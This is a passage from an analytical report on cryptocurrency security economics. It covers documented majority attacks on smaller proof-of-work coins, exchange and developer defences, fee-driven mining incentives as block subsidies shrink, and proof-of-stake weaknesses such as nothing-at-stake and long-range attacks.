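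A tax on electricity would reduce how much miners use. If it doubled the price of power everywhere, a given mining reward would pay for roughly half as much electricity. Attackers would also pay the tax, so an attack would cost about the same in dollars. A tax in one country would mainly encourage miners to move, as many did after China banned mining.

### Whether proof of stake is cheaper

The free-entry argument suggests that proof of stake does not provide security without this expense, though its supporters say it does. Validators give up the use of their coins, so more people will stake until the reward only just compensates the last of them. Budish therefore applies the same three equations to proof of stake, with c as the cost of locking up coins, and treats the environmental damage as a separate question.

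The equations measure costs to participants, which can differ greatly from the resources society uses up. When a miner burns $100 of electricity, nobody else can use it. When Alice buys $100,000 of ether to stake instead of lending the money to a factory, she gives up the interest, but the seller can lend the factory the $100,000. The new ether she earns comes at the expense of other holders, whose coins lose value as the supply grows, so this part of the cost is a transfer from them to her.

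Some of the costs of staking are real losses. Validators need computers and people to run them. Alice may be unable to sell her coins in an emergency, and she risks penalties if her software fails. But staking uses very little electricity compared with Bitcoin. The 39 million ETH now staked would be enough for about 1.2 million validators with 32 ETH each. If each ran on its own 100-watt computer, they would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the estimate for Bitcoin. In practice, many validators share a computer.

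Proof of stake therefore wastes far less, but users can't necessarily get the same security for a smaller reward. In Budish's equations, security depends on how much an attacker would have to pay, and an attacker who could borrow coins for a few hours might pay very little. Many holders intend to keep their ether for years and lose little by locking it up, so they might lend it cheaply. As with mining machines, an attacker who owns the coins has more to lose than one who borrows them, but only if the currency's price falls or the protocol can confiscate the attacker's stake.

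The two systems also differ in how an outsider could gain control. *Hostile Blockchain Takeovers* (Bonneau, 2018) compares several ways an attacker who wants to disrupt a currency could gain a majority, and finds fundamental differences between them. Under proof of work, a saboteur with enough money can order new machines without the consent of existing miners, whereas under proof of stake the saboteur has to obtain coins that already belong to someone else, and buying that many would drive up their price.

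## Majority attacks that have happened

Thieves have used majority attacks to rob cryptocurrency exchanges many times, but the known cases all involve coins much smaller than Bitcoin. Exchanges are convenient targets because they let strangers deposit large sums and swap one coin for another within hours. The best documented case is a theft from the exchange OKEx on Ethereum Classic, a network that split from Ethereum in 2016 and kept proof of work when Ethereum gave it up.

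### Twelve hours on Ethereum Classic

The attacker opened five OKEx accounts between 26 June and 9 July 2020, according to CoinGeek's summary of the exchange's report. At the end of July it deposited 68,230 ZEC (Zcash's coin) and traded them for 807,260 ETC (Ethereum Classic's coin), worth $5.6 million. It then withdrew the ETC to its own wallets. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* traced what happened next by comparing the two branches of the chain (times are in UTC).

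- 31 July, 16:36: the attacker began mining a secret branch with rented hashrate.
- 17:00 to 17:40: it created transactions that moved the 807,260 ETC to other wallets it controlled, and put them only in the secret blocks.
- 18:00 to 02:50: on the public chain, it sent the same coins back to OKEx in small amounts. OKEx credited the deposits, and the attacker sold them for 78,941 ZEC and withdrew those.
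- 1 August, 04:53: it published the secret branch, which was longer and replaced 3,615 public blocks. The deposits at OKEx disappeared from the ledger.

The attacker now had all its ETC back and about 10,700 more ZEC than it started with. The secret blocks contained only 11 transactions, which probably encouraged an early theory that a large miner had lost its internet connection.

The attacker rented the hashrate on NiceHash, an online market, at double the usual price, for about 17.5 bitcoins, or $192,000. Block rewards of about 13,000 ETC, worth roughly $90,000, recovered about half of this, as Budish's free-entry argument implies for someone who pays double for hashrate. The net cost was about $102,000, less than 2% of the sum stolen. The attacker also needed $5.6 million in coins to pass through the exchange, which was probably a greater obstacle than the rent.

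The last deposit left the attacker's wallets two hours before the release, so OKEx made its customers wait at most two hours. If the attack's net cost per hour had stayed the same, OKEx would have needed a wait of about four weeks to make the theft unprofitable. Renting hashrate for that long might have raised its price, in which case a shorter wait would have been enough.

### Other thefts

Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* found that the same miner attacked again within a week. The miner spent 15 hours mining a second secret branch and tried to double-spend 465,444 ETC. About 238,000 ETC, worth $1.68 million, went through the exchange Bitfinex and another service. OKEx (2020) said that it had covered the losses from the first attack and avoided losses in the second because it had suspended ETC deposits. A third attack on 29 August replaced more than 7,000 blocks, according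 to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

The coin had been attacked before, in January 2019. Perkins Coie's *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* puts the losses from that attack at 219,500 ETC, or $1.1 million. The largest known theft was on Bitcoin Gold, a 2017 offshoot of Bitcoin, where attackers double-spent about $17.5 million in May 2018. Moroz and colleagues list the exchange Bittrex as the victim.

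The attacks for which the depth of the reorganisation is known vary greatly in size.

| Attack | Blocks replaced | Sum double-spent | Source of hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litecoin Cash, July 2019 (six attacks) | 40 to 100 each | $50,000 in total | Probably rented |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 (two attacks) | About 15 each | $70,000 in total | Probably rented |
| Bitcoin Gold, July 2020 | None (nodes rejected 1,300 secret blocks) | None | Rented on NiceHash |
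| Ethereum Classic, 31 July 2020 | 3,615 | $5.6 million | Rented on NiceHash |
| Ethereum Classic, 5–6 August 2020 | 4,236 | $1.68 million | Same miner as on 31 July |

The Reorg Tracker, which James Lovejoy built at MIT, monitored 20 proof-of-work coins from July 2019 to February 2020 and recorded 18 double-spends on four of them. One took $30 from a Vertcoin user, and another took $10 on the Expanse network. Attacks for such small sums must have cost very little, unless the attackers were practising.

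Attackers have also reorganised the blockchains of coins that need specialised mining machines. In August 2021 they repeatedly reorganised Bitcoin SV, which uses the same hash function as Bitcoin but has a small fraction of its hashrate. In the most prominent recent case, Qubic disrupted Monero's ledger in 2025 without holding a lasting majority of the hashrate.

### What made these coins easy targets

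According to *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold* (Lovejoy, 2020), a coin is cheap to attack when it has a low hashrate, it isn't the largest coin using its algorithm, and there is an active rental market for machines that can mine it.

In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues found that NiceHash offered hashrate equal to about 0.5% of Bitcoin's and 2% of Ethereum's, but it regularly offered 70 times Expanse's entire hashrate.

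An attacker doesn't always need to rent hashrate. At that time, the largest Bitcoin pool had more than three times the hashrate of all Bitcoin Cash miners combined and could have switched to Bitcoin Cash using the same machines. The Reorg Tracker was monitoring Bitcoin Cash but recorded no double-spends. Enough available hashrate evidently doesn't lead to an attack if the people who control it prefer to mine honestly.

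Most victims released money too soon. When thieves reorganised about 15 blocks of Bitcoin Gold in January 2020, the exchange Binance let customers withdraw deposits after 12 blocks. At NiceHash's prices for rented computing power, each reorganisation cost about $1,700 and earned about the same amount in block rewards, so the thieves would have lost little even if they had failed to defraud anyone.

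### Whether attackers suffer when the price falls

A majority attack should be less attractive if it destroys the value of the coins being stolen. An event study can test this by comparing a coin's return around the time of an attack with the return predicted from its past behaviour. *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks* (Shanaev, Shuraeva et al., 2019) used this method on 14 attacks on 13 coins and found an immediate fall of 12% to 15%. Prices had not recovered a week later, according to The Block's *There is evidence of pump-and-dump schemes prior to 51% crypto attacks*.

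A price fall of 12% to 15% would have cost the OKEx thief roughly $670,000 to $840,000 on 807,260 ETC, which is more than the rent for the machines but far less than the $5.6 million stolen. Someone who rents machines loses nothing else, but an owner would lose much more because the machines would also fall in value. If miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity, as in the earlier example, a permanent price fall of the same size would reduce the value of their machines by 30% to 38%, or around $2 billion for the owner of half of Bitcoin's machines. But all the coins in the study were much smaller than Bitcoin, whose price might react very differently.

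Price changes also varied a lot around the average. Fortune (2018) reported that Bitcoin Gold's price fell only slightly after the $17.5 million theft. It rose after the January 2020 attacks (Bambrough, 2020, *Bitcoin Rival Suffers Devastating Attack*). Litecoin Cash's price stayed fairly stable after its six attacks.

Shanaev and colleagues also found signs that pump-and-dump schemes, in which someone drives up a price to sell at the top, had preceded attacks. Part of the later fall may therefore have been the end of an artificial rise. Such schemes would also mean that some attackers profited from price movements instead of losing money on them.

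### Victims who fight back

OKEx could have responded to the theft by renting hashrate and extending the original chain until it overtook the attacker's. The first counterattack is usually cheap because the original blocks already exist, so the victim only has to mine enough new ones to regain the lead.

Moroz and colleagues worked out when the threat of a counterattack would prevent the theft. Let v be the value of the stolen coins, c the net cost of each attack or counterattack, and γ the fraction of the original price lost each time. After t attacks the coins are worth (1 − γt)v, and the thief stops fighting when this falls below c. Giving up would also damage the victim's reputation by an amount r, so the victim keeps fighting until (1 − γt)v + r falls below c.

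If r is large enough, the victim is the last to have a reason to fight. The thief's final attack would then fail, so the thief won't make it. The attack before that would fail for the same reason, and so on back to the first, which the thief therefore never begins. A sufficient condition is

r > γv

With γ at 15%, the upper end of the price falls that Shanaev and colleagues found, OKEx would have met this condition if the theft did more than $840,000 of damage to its reputation, which is plausible for a large exchange. However, the thief has to know that the exchange is ready to fight, and the exchange needs software that detects a deep reorganisation and automatically starts renting hashrate. The argument also assumes that fighting becomes less profitable each time, which the price data don't consistently support. A thief who robs several exchanges at once also has more at stake than any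 one of them, and the second Ethereum Classic attack had at least two victims.

There is some evidence that victims fight back. In February 2020, the Reorg Tracker recorded eight reorganisations of Bitcoin Gold that looked like three contests. Two consisted of an attack and a counterattack, and in the third each side reorganised the chain twice. The apparent victim made the last move every time, as the model would predict. But the model also predicts that a thief facing a determined victim won't attack, and nobody has identified the people involved. Lovejoy's MIT master's thesis (2020), which analyses the tracker's data, concludes only that counterattacking "may be a viable strategy".

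### Longer waits and limits on rewriting

Most exchanges responded by waiting for more blocks. Binance raised its requirement for Bitcoin Gold withdrawals from 12 blocks to 20, and OKEx planned longer waits for Ethereum Classic. Waiting longer requires no change to the coin and no new authority to decide which chain is valid. But if block rewards cover the cost of renting hashrate, eight more blocks add almost nothing to the attacker's net cost. The attacker must hold a majority for longer, which is harder when hashrate is scarce, but honest customers also have to wait longer.

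Bitcoin Gold's developers first responded to the thefts of May 2018 by proposing a new hash function a week later. They hoped the change would shut out attackers who had gathered hashrate for the old one. The new function suited ordinary graphics cards, which many people owned and could rent out, and more attacks followed in 2020.

In July 2020 Bitcoin Gold's developers stopped an attack with a checkpoint, a rule in the software that fixes a particular block as part of the valid chain. The attacker had begun mining a secret branch on 1 July with hashrate rented on NiceHash. According to Bitcoin Gold (2020), the team detected this early and privately sent pools and exchanges a new version of the software with a checkpoint at block 640,650, mined on 2 July. Unaware of the checkpoint, the attacker kept mining until 10 July and then published more than 1,300 blocks, all of which the updated nodes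 rejected.

The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020) reported that the attacker had hoped to collect more than 8,000 coins, worth about $75,000. That is close to the rewards for 1,300 blocks at the time, so the figure may not include any planned double-spend. Because of the checkpoint, the attacker received no rewards to cover the cost of ten days of rented mining power.

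This defence worked because pools and exchanges trusted a small team to identify the honest chain. Anyone without the update had to install it or manually enter a command to reject the attacker's branch. The same team could have used a private checkpoint to protect a friend's payment or cancel an enemy's.

In August, Bitcoin Gold replaced the emergency checkpoint with an automatic rule. Each node now treats a block as final once enough blocks and enough time have passed, and rejects any branch that would replace it. The team calculated that 99.92% of recent blocks would have become final by their 19th confirmation. Nobody has to choose the checkpoints, but if a break in the network lasts long enough, each side will finalise its own blocks and reject the other's, leaving the two sides permanently split. A new node wasn't running when the blocks arrived, so it can't tell which branch came first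 and has to rely on a source its operator trusts.

Refusing a deep reorganisation protects users only if nearly everyone refuses the same one. During the first attack on Ethereum Classic in August 2020, a bug in OpenEthereum, a widely used program, stopped nodes running it from accepting the attacker's deep reorganisation. Those nodes stayed on the original chain, which some miners kept extending, while nodes running other software moved to the attacker's chain. Bitquery (2020) concluded that the split made the damage worse.

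Validators who agree on which history to keep can also undo valid payments. On 30 August 2026, the validators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks to reverse a $74 million exploit, erasing nearly two hours of transactions (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). The exploit's victims had good reason to welcome the reversal, but anyone who had received an unrelated payment in those two hours had it erased, like the victim of a double-spend.

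### Why the largest coins have escaped

Moroz and colleagues knew of no double-spend on Bitcoin or Ethereum between 2015 and February 2020 that relied on superior hashrate. None has come to light since, either on Bitcoin or on Ethereum before it stopped using proof of work. A deep reorganisation would be hard to hide, because every node running at the time would see it. In 2013 someone double-spent bitcoins worth about $10,000, but didn't need a majority of the hashrate because a software bug had split the network.

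This record is good evidence that an ordinary thief cannot cheaply rent a majority of Bitcoin's hashrate, but weaker evidence that the rewards of an attack are too small. Single Bitcoin transactions have moved more than $1 billion, but many may have been between wallets with the same owner, or between companies that could sue each other, so a thief could not have stolen those sums by double-spending.

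Thieves also have easier ways to steal cryptocurrency than double-spending. The double-spends that Moroz and colleagues list total about $19.5 million, nearly all of it from Bitcoin Gold in May 2018. They cite a Wall Street Journal estimate that thieves stole more than $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency by other means between 2014 and 2018. Stealing the keys to an exchange's wallets requires no hashrate and works even on a coin perfectly protected against reorganisations.

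There is even less evidence about people who already control large amounts of hashrate. In May 2019, after hackers stole $40 million in bitcoin from Binance, its chief executive considered asking large mining pools to reverse the theft by rewriting the chain. He dropped the idea, so nobody found out whether the pools would have agreed or whether their members would have left.

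## Mining when fees replace new coins

The reward for a block largely determines what a majority attack on Bitcoin costs, and nearly all of that reward is new coins. The protocol halves the number of new coins per block about every four years, so miners will come to depend on transaction fees. Fees vary from block to block, which can make it profitable for miners to break rules they would have no reason to break if the payment were fixed.

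### The halving schedule

Bitcoin's first blocks each paid 50 new coins, called the block subsidy. The protocol halves the subsidy every 210,000 blocks, so block number h pays

50 / 2^n, where n is h/210,000 rounded down

Bitcoin's block subsidies will add up to just under 21 million coins. After four halvings, the subsidy is 3.125 coins per block, or 450 coins a day at 144 blocks a day. The next halving comes at block 1,050,000, around April 2028. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) puts the end of the subsidy around 2140.

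BTC Mining Markets counted 38.69 coins in fees over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026, or 0.0192 coins per block. These fees added 0.61% to the subsidy, down from 0.72% in the previous period. Bitcoin's price also fell, from about $81,000 on 29 October to about $60,000 on 27 November, which cut the reward for a block to about $189,000. The table shows the effect of later halvings if the price and fees stayed at these levels.

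| From | New coins per block | New coins per day | Fees as share of revenue | Value of block reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.125 | 450 | 0.6% | $189,000 |
| 2028 | 1.563 | 225 | 1.2% | $95,000 |
| 2032 | 0.781 | 112.5 | 2.4% | $48,000 |
| 2036 | 0.391 | 56.3 | 4.7% | $25,000 |
| 2040 | 0.195 | 28.1 | 8.9% | $13,000 |
| 2056 | 0.012 | 1.8 | 61% | $1,900 |

Fees would not overtake new coins until 2056, when miners would earn 1% of what they now earn per block. The halvings would be offset if the price doubled every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. Without new coins or a higher price, fees would have to rise 164-fold to replace today's reward. At 2,000 transactions per block, the average fee would rise from 58 cents to about $94.

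So far, fees have grown in dollars only because the coin's price has risen. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) reports that over the past decade the price rose from about $400 to about $72,000, while the fees in a block fell from about 0.28 coins to about 0.02. In dollars, fees rose from roughly $110 to $1,500 per block, which is still tiny compared with the subsidy.

### Stealing a rich block

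Even if fees eventually added up to enough, they would be spread unevenly across blocks. *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues, 2016) studies a Bitcoin with no subsidy, in which fees arrive at a steady rate and every block has room for all waiting transactions. A block found an hour after the previous one earns about six times as much as one found after ten minutes, and a block found after a few seconds earns almost nothing.

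Suppose the newest block collected 100 coins in fees, and new transactions have since offered only 5 more. Alice can extend that block and earn 5 coins. She can also build a rival block on the one before it, take 55 of the 105 coins and leave 50. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting. The two branches are then the same length. Miners who stay with the block they saw first will ignore hers, but any who choose the branch with more unclaimed fees will build on hers, which leaves 50 coins instead of 5.

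Let w be the chance that the next block extends Alice's. Undercutting pays if 55w is greater than 5, so she needs only 9.1% of the hashrate to follow her. This ignores the chance that someone undercuts her in turn. A subsidy of S coins changes the condition to

w > (S + e) / (S + u)

where e is what she would earn in fees by extending the newest block and u what she would earn by undercutting it. With today's subsidy and a typical block, Alice would need more than 99% of the hashrate to follow her, even if no new fees had arrived and she took back nearly everything in the old block. With the 2056 subsidy and the same fees, she would need 39%.

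Carlsten and colleagues also worked out how many loyal miners it would take to make undercutting unprofitable in general. Let G be the fees in the newest block and X the fees that have arrived since, each averaging 1. A miner who never forks earns X, or 1 on average. An undercutter extends the chain when X is larger and takes G when G is larger. Each case contributes 3/4 to average earnings, but the second pays only if the next miner isn't loyal to the older block. With a share y of loyal miners, undercutting pays if

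3/4 + (1 − y) × 3/4 > 1

which holds whenever y is below two thirds. A majority of loyal miners is therefore not enough to stop it.

Undercutters can also undercut each other. In simulations with 200 miners who learned from experience, miners did best by leaving slightly more in fees for the next miner than their rivals left, so they claimed less and less. With only eight large miners, less aggressive strategies won, because a large miner has a fair chance of finding two blocks in a row and securing its own reward. Bitcoin has a few large pools, so it looks more like the eight-miner case.

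Carlsten and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if miners are very small and never replace more than the newest block. In this equilibrium, users pay miners who deliberately leave transactions out. No miner claims more than the fees from one average block interval, and the backlog of unconfirmed transactions grows with the square root of time.

### Pausing between blocks

When a new block takes all the waiting fees, the next one is briefly worth nothing, but mining it still uses electricity. Miners would do better to switch off until enough fees arrive to cover that expense. Suppose that running every machine all the time would cost 60% of all fees in electricity. By Carlsten and colleagues' formula, miners would then sit idle for 3.75 minutes of every ten, and the difficulty would fall to keep blocks on schedule. An attacker who never paused would outpace them with 38.5% of the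 hashrate instead of 50%.

Carlsten and colleagues accept that switching machines on and off every ten minutes may be impractical. Pauses could also encourage the concentration of mining power. Tsabary and Eyal (2018) found in *The Gap Game* that miners of different sizes would choose different starting times and would gain by forming coalitions.

Kılıç and Akar estimated when these pauses, known as mining gaps, might begin on Bitcoin. In their model a block has limited room, and fees that don't fit carry over to the next. If miners can enter and leave freely, a gap forms when

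running costs / machine costs > (new coins + fees available at once) / fees that build up between blocks

They put the left side at 1.5, which matches the earlier assumption that miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity and 40% on machines. In the summer of 2026 the right side was (3.125 + 0.0045)/0.0154, or 203. If the price and fees don't change, the right side will drop below 1.5 at the 2056 halving. By 2070 the gap would last 2.4 minutes, and an attacker would need 43% of the hashrate.

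The gap is much worse if miners cannot leave. With the hashrate fixed at its 2026 level, it appears in 2028 at 1.6 minutes and reaches 5.8 minutes in 2032. The real network should fall between the two cases, because miners who have already paid for machines keep them running as long as they cover their electricity. With a fixed hashrate, a gap appears when electricity costs more than the part of the reward available at once. Kılıç and Akar put electricity at about 60% of that part between July and October 2026. At bitcoin's price and difficulty on 27 November, the figure is 80% to 85%, so a further fall in bitcoin's price could push it past 100% before the next halving. With fees this low, miners would have little to wait for, and those with expensive power would more likely shut down for weeks than pause for minutes.

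Gaps could also disrupt the difficulty adjustment. When the difficulty falls, each guess is more likely to succeed and miners also start sooner, so blocks may arrive much faster than intended and the next correction may overshoot. Kim and Seo (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* that block times may then never settle at ten minutes, particularly while fees are low relative to the subsidy. They calculated that Bitcoin came close to these conditions in 2022 and 2023. But they found no deliberate pauses in the hashrate data for those years, as Kılıç and Akar report.

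Kılıç and Akar also conclude that cheap mining machines are dangerous. If machines cost almost nothing, people would buy many of them and run them only during the minutes when fees were high. When running costs are ten times machine costs, the gap arrives in 2044 instead of 2056. Their conclusion depends on measuring security by the share of hashrate an attacker needs. In the same model, cheaper machines increase the work behind each block, so an attacker would need more machines, though each would cost less.

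### Selfish mining without the wait

Selfish mining on today's Bitcoin loses money until the difficulty falls. Carlsten and colleagues found that it is profitable immediately when fees are the only income. The transactions in an orphan block return to the waiting list, and the miner of a later block collects their fees, so the attack redistributes income without destroying any.

A selfish miner can also choose which blocks to hide based on their fees. A block found seconds after the last one contains almost no fees, so the miner risks little by hiding it and may start to build a secret lead. The miner does better to publish a block with high fees at once. With a third of the hashrate and no help from other miners in ties, a miner earns about a third of the fees from either honest mining or the standard selfish mining attack, but about 38% from this selective version. The selective version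 earns more than honest mining for a miner of any size, although a small miner would hide only blocks with almost no fees.

Fees can already spike. On 22 August 2024, the service Babylon began accepting deposits on Bitcoin up to a limit of 1,000 coins, and people bid against each other to get their deposits in. *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) reports that fees jumped from 0.138 coins in one block to 9.515 in the next. They averaged 9.64 coins per block over seven blocks, and the total for those seven was well above the total for the 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026.

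Bahrani and colleagues modelled a miner who earns a subsidy, steadily arriving fees and an occasional large bonus. The share of hashrate needed to profit from selective withholding was about 22% lower than with a subsidy alone. For an attacker who loses every tie, it fell from 33% to about 26%. An attacker pursuing bonuses could sometimes profit with less than 10% of the hashrate. These results require rewards that differ substantially between blocks. When fees make up 0.6% of income, nearly every block is worth the same, so choosing which blocks to withhold gains the attacker almost nothing.

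Some evidence suggests that miners respond to differences in fees. *Unruly by Design* (Schär, Thürkauf and Yermack, 2026) analysed transactions waiting on the Bitcoin network between 2017 and 2025. When a block had collected much more in fees than the next one could, rival blocks at the same height were more common. The next block was also less likely to appear within seconds, as if some miners were still trying to replace the last one. A pause in mining would explain the delay but not the extra rivals. Congestion might explain both if it slows the spread of blocks, so the correlation alone doesn't prove intent. Thürkauf, summarising the research, says the effect is small while the subsidy dominates.

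### Backlogs, shared fees and permanent new coins

Miners have less reason to undercut or pause if plenty of high-fee transactions are always waiting. *Mitigating Undercutting Attacks* (2024), a student thesis published by MIT, questions Carlsten and colleagues' assumption that blocks have room for all waiting transactions. Carlsten and colleagues expected a backlog to weaken their results but not eliminate them. Of 1,000 Bitcoin blocks in July 2016, 702 were full, but total fees per block still varied widely among the full ones, with a mean of 0.49 coins and a standard deviation of 0.25.

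More recent data suggest that full blocks offer little protection by themselves. Blocks were 98% full in the summer of 2026, but Kılıç and Akar estimate that only about 23% of an average block's fees were available as soon as the previous block appeared. The rest came from higher-fee transactions that arrived later. In the congested early months of 2024, the share available at once was about half.

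A valuable backlog also requires users to keep paying high fees and waiting. *Cap the Gap* (2020) argues that users have reason to pay less, because one person's fee cannot make miners start earlier. Each user gains by paying little and relying on other users' fees, which lengthens the gap before miners start. A compulsory minimum fee would help shorten the gap, but it would make every payment more expensive.

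Another option is to spread fees over many blocks. *Fee-Redistribution Smart Contracts for Transaction-Fee-Based Regime of Blockchains* (Budinský, Stančíková and Homoliak, 2023) proposes putting part of each block's fees into a fund that pays later miners. If the fund took 80% of fees and paid the miner of each block a steady 10 coins, Alice in the earlier example would earn 11 coins by extending the 100-coin block and 21 by undercutting it. She would then need 52% of the hashrate to follow her, up from 9.1% without the fund.

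Smoothing creates no new coins, so it costs holders nothing, but it doesn't increase miners' total income either. It also gives users and miners a reason to avoid the fund. If Bob pays a pool 10 coins privately, the pool keeps all 10, but it would keep only 2 if he paid the same fee in the normal way.

Carlsten and colleagues preferred to keep paying miners in new coins forever, as Monero and Dogecoin do. In Kılıç and Akar's model, a larger subsidy is the only change that shortens the gap while increasing both the hashrate and the work behind each block. Holders pay for the subsidy because their coins become a smaller share of the supply. Bitcoin had issued about 20.1 million coins by late November 2026. If it kept the subsidy at 3.125 coins, it would add about 164,000 a year, or 0.82% of the supply. At a price of $60,000, that would cost the holder of one coin about $490 a year, and the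 percentage would shrink as the supply grew. Issuing 0.1% a year would cost that holder $60 but pay miners only about $23,000 per block.

Permanent issuance charges people according to how much they hold, which makes some sense because an attack would threaten all of their savings. With fees, someone who buys bitcoin and never moves it pays nothing for years of protection. But permanent issuance would break the promise of a 21 million limit that many holders rely on, and users who rejected the change could split the network. It also leaves older problems in place, such as block withholding, which Qubic carried out on Monero in 2025 despite Monero's permanent subsidy.

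### Fewer machines and more AI

Miners have come under pressure long before fees matter much. The difficulty figures given earlier imply that Bitcoin's hashrate peaked at about 1.12 zettahashes (1.12 × 10²¹ guesses) per second in October 2025 and fell 20% to 0.89 by mid-June 2026. It recovered to 1.06 in October, slipped to 0.97 in mid-November and returned to 1.04 on 27 November. Chance typically moves an estimate based on 2,016 blocks by about 2%, so it cannot explain the 20% fall, but it may account for part of the November swings. Estimates from a single day's blocks are much noisier and can peak considerably higher.

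Some of the electricity that mining companies control now serves AI. Daodu (2026) reported in November that Bitcoin miners now earn a third of their revenue from AI. Mining chips can't run AI models, but miners can offer AI companies land, buildings and, above all, a connection to the power grid.

Mining has become a poor use of that connection. Kılıç and Akar's figures imply that between July and October an average machine earned about 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, counting the power used for cooling. At the price and difficulty of 27 November, it earned about 6 cents. A miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power has 1 cent left for machines, buildings and staff. The miner would do better with any AI tenant who covered the power bill and paid more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on top.

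AI's share of revenue doesn't show how many mining machines it has displaced, since companies can also build new sites for AI work. The share can rise even without any change in equipment. If a company earns a third of its revenue from AI and its mining income falls by 26%, as Bitcoin's price did between 29 October and 27 November, AI's share rises to 40%.

### What idle machines are worth to an attacker

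The cost of a short attack on Bitcoin depends on the block reward, so a lower hashrate doesn't necessarily make an attack cheaper. But an attacker could cheaply buy or rent the machines left idle. Those machines have already lost most of their value, so their owners would lose little more if an attack lowered Bitcoin's price.

Enough new machines to match the network in late November would cost about $27 billion at $25.70 per trillion guesses per second, the price that Kılıç and Akar quote for a recent model. Old machines should be much cheaper. One that uses 30 joules per trillion guesses, about twice as much as a large listed miner's machines use, now earns only 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who pays 5 cents for that electricity would switch it off, but the loss would be trivial for an attacker who needed the machine for two hours.

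The number of idle machines limits this threat. If one buyer had acquired every machine that stopped between October 2025 and June 2026, and all of them still worked, the buyer would have had 20% of the combined hashrate. By Nakamoto's formula, that gives a 1.4% chance of reversing a payment after six blocks. Adding machines that miners had retired earlier would raise that chance.

A halving without a rise in price could idle many more machines. At the November price and with power at 5 cents, miners would switch off machines until roughly 40% of the hashrate was idle. An attacker who controlled all the idle hashrate would have about an even chance of reversing six blocks and would spend less than $400,000 an hour on electricity. Secretly gathering those machines from thousands of owners would be difficult, but the owners would have good reason to accept an offer.

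Running enough machines to match the network in late November would also take 18 to 19 gigawatts of power. Machines that stop because the price has fallen usually stay plugged in, and an attacker could rent them in place. Machines removed to make room for AI lose their power supply, so a buyer would have to find another site before using them.

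## Proof-of-stake deviations that cost almost nothing

An attacker on Bitcoin needs mining machines and the electricity to run them. A proof-of-stake validator adds a block or casts a vote by signing a message, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Signing a second, conflicting message costs no more than signing the first, and a validator that stays silent loses only the reward for that turn.

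### Signing both sides of a fork

Suppose a blockchain forks into branches A and B, and Alice thinks A has a 90% chance of winning. A block earns 5 coins, which will have value only if its branch wins. Oettler's *Nothing at Stake / Costless Simulation* uses these numbers to compare a validator's choices. The last column below adds a miner who would earn 5 coins on average by putting all her hashrate on the winning branch.

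| Choice | Validator's expected reward | Miner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extend A only | 4.5 coins | 4.5 coins |
| Extend B only | 0.5 coins | 0.5 coins |
| Extend both | 5 coins | 2.5 coins, with half her hashrate on each |

When a blockchain forks, a proof-of-work miner has to guess which branch will win, and mining on that branch makes it more likely to win. A proof-of-stake validator earns the most by signing both branches, however likely each is to win. This is the nothing-at-stake problem. If all other validators signed both branches, someone with 1% of the stake could decide the winner by signing only one. She could double-spend by paying Bob on branch A and then signing only branch B.

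According to eth2book.info, Ethereum addresses this problem mainly by confiscating part of the stake of anyone who signs conflicting messages. Early proof-of-stake designs had no such penalty, and critics doubted that a penalty could solve the whole problem.

### Poelstra's objection and Saleh's reply

The cryptographer Andrew Poelstra made the best-known case against proof of stake. He called it fundamentally flawed in *Distributed Consensus from Proof of Stake is Impossible* (2014) and set out the argument more carefully in *On Stake and Consensus* (2015). Miners use up energy, which is scarce whatever the ledger records, whereas a validator's deposit is itself an entry in the ledger. Nodes have to identify the right ledger before they can tell whose deposit is at risk, so they can't use the deposit to decide which ledger is right.

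Poelstra accepted that a penalty could deter people from publishing two conflicting histories, but it can't stop anyone from building many histories in private and publishing the most profitable one. In some designs, a validator could use a technique called grinding, trying different versions of a block until she found one that also selected her to produce the next block. He also expected validators to steer the ledger towards histories in which they held more of the stake, for example by censoring transactions that would bring in new stakeholders.

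The table above counts only block rewards, but a validator also owns coins, which lose value if the ledger stays divided. *Blockchain Without Waste* (Saleh, 2021) responded to the nothing-at-stake problem with a formal model. It proved that if block rewards are small enough, there is an equilibrium in which validators agree as soon as possible, and none in which a fork persists.

A simplified version shows why the size of the reward matters. Let b be the block reward, π the chance that the weaker branch wins, h the number of coins Alice holds and d the fraction by which the coin's price falls if she prolongs the fork. Signing the weaker branch as well pays only if

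πb > dh

In the example, πb is 0.5 coins. If Alice holds 1,000 coins, the extra signature is a mistake if the price falls by more than 0.05%. If she holds 32, the price has to fall by more than 1.6%.

One validator among thousands does little to prolong a fork by herself, so d may be close to zero for her even if a lasting fork would be ruinous. Newman's small miners faced the same choice when an attacker offered them bribes. The argument also assumes that validators bear the loss. A company that stakes its customers' coins keeps a fee and loses little when the price falls, and someone who has bet against the coin gains. Saleh's result is therefore a good reason to think that ordinary validators won't prolong a fork by accident, but a weaker reason to think that an attacker who wants a fork will fail.

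Other designers have tried to build the incentive for honesty into the rewards. In the paper that introduced the proof-of-stake protocol Ouroboros, Kiayias and co-authors proved that its reward mechanism makes honesty an approximate Nash equilibrium. This means that a participant who deviates alone may still gain, but only by a small amount.

### Rewriting history with old keys

Alice stakes 32 ETH, withdraws it two years later and sells it. Her signing key still works for blocks dated to when she was a validator. She no longer has a stake to lose, so she might sell the key. A thief might also find it on an old computer.

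An attacker who collects enough such keys can go back to a block from that period and sign a different history from there. Signing blocks doesn't require solving a puzzle, so the attacker can produce years of them quickly. In the new history, every signature is genuine, the former validators never withdrew their coins, and the attacker can include or leave out any payment. This is called a long-range attack, and Poelstra calls the weakness behind it costless simulation.

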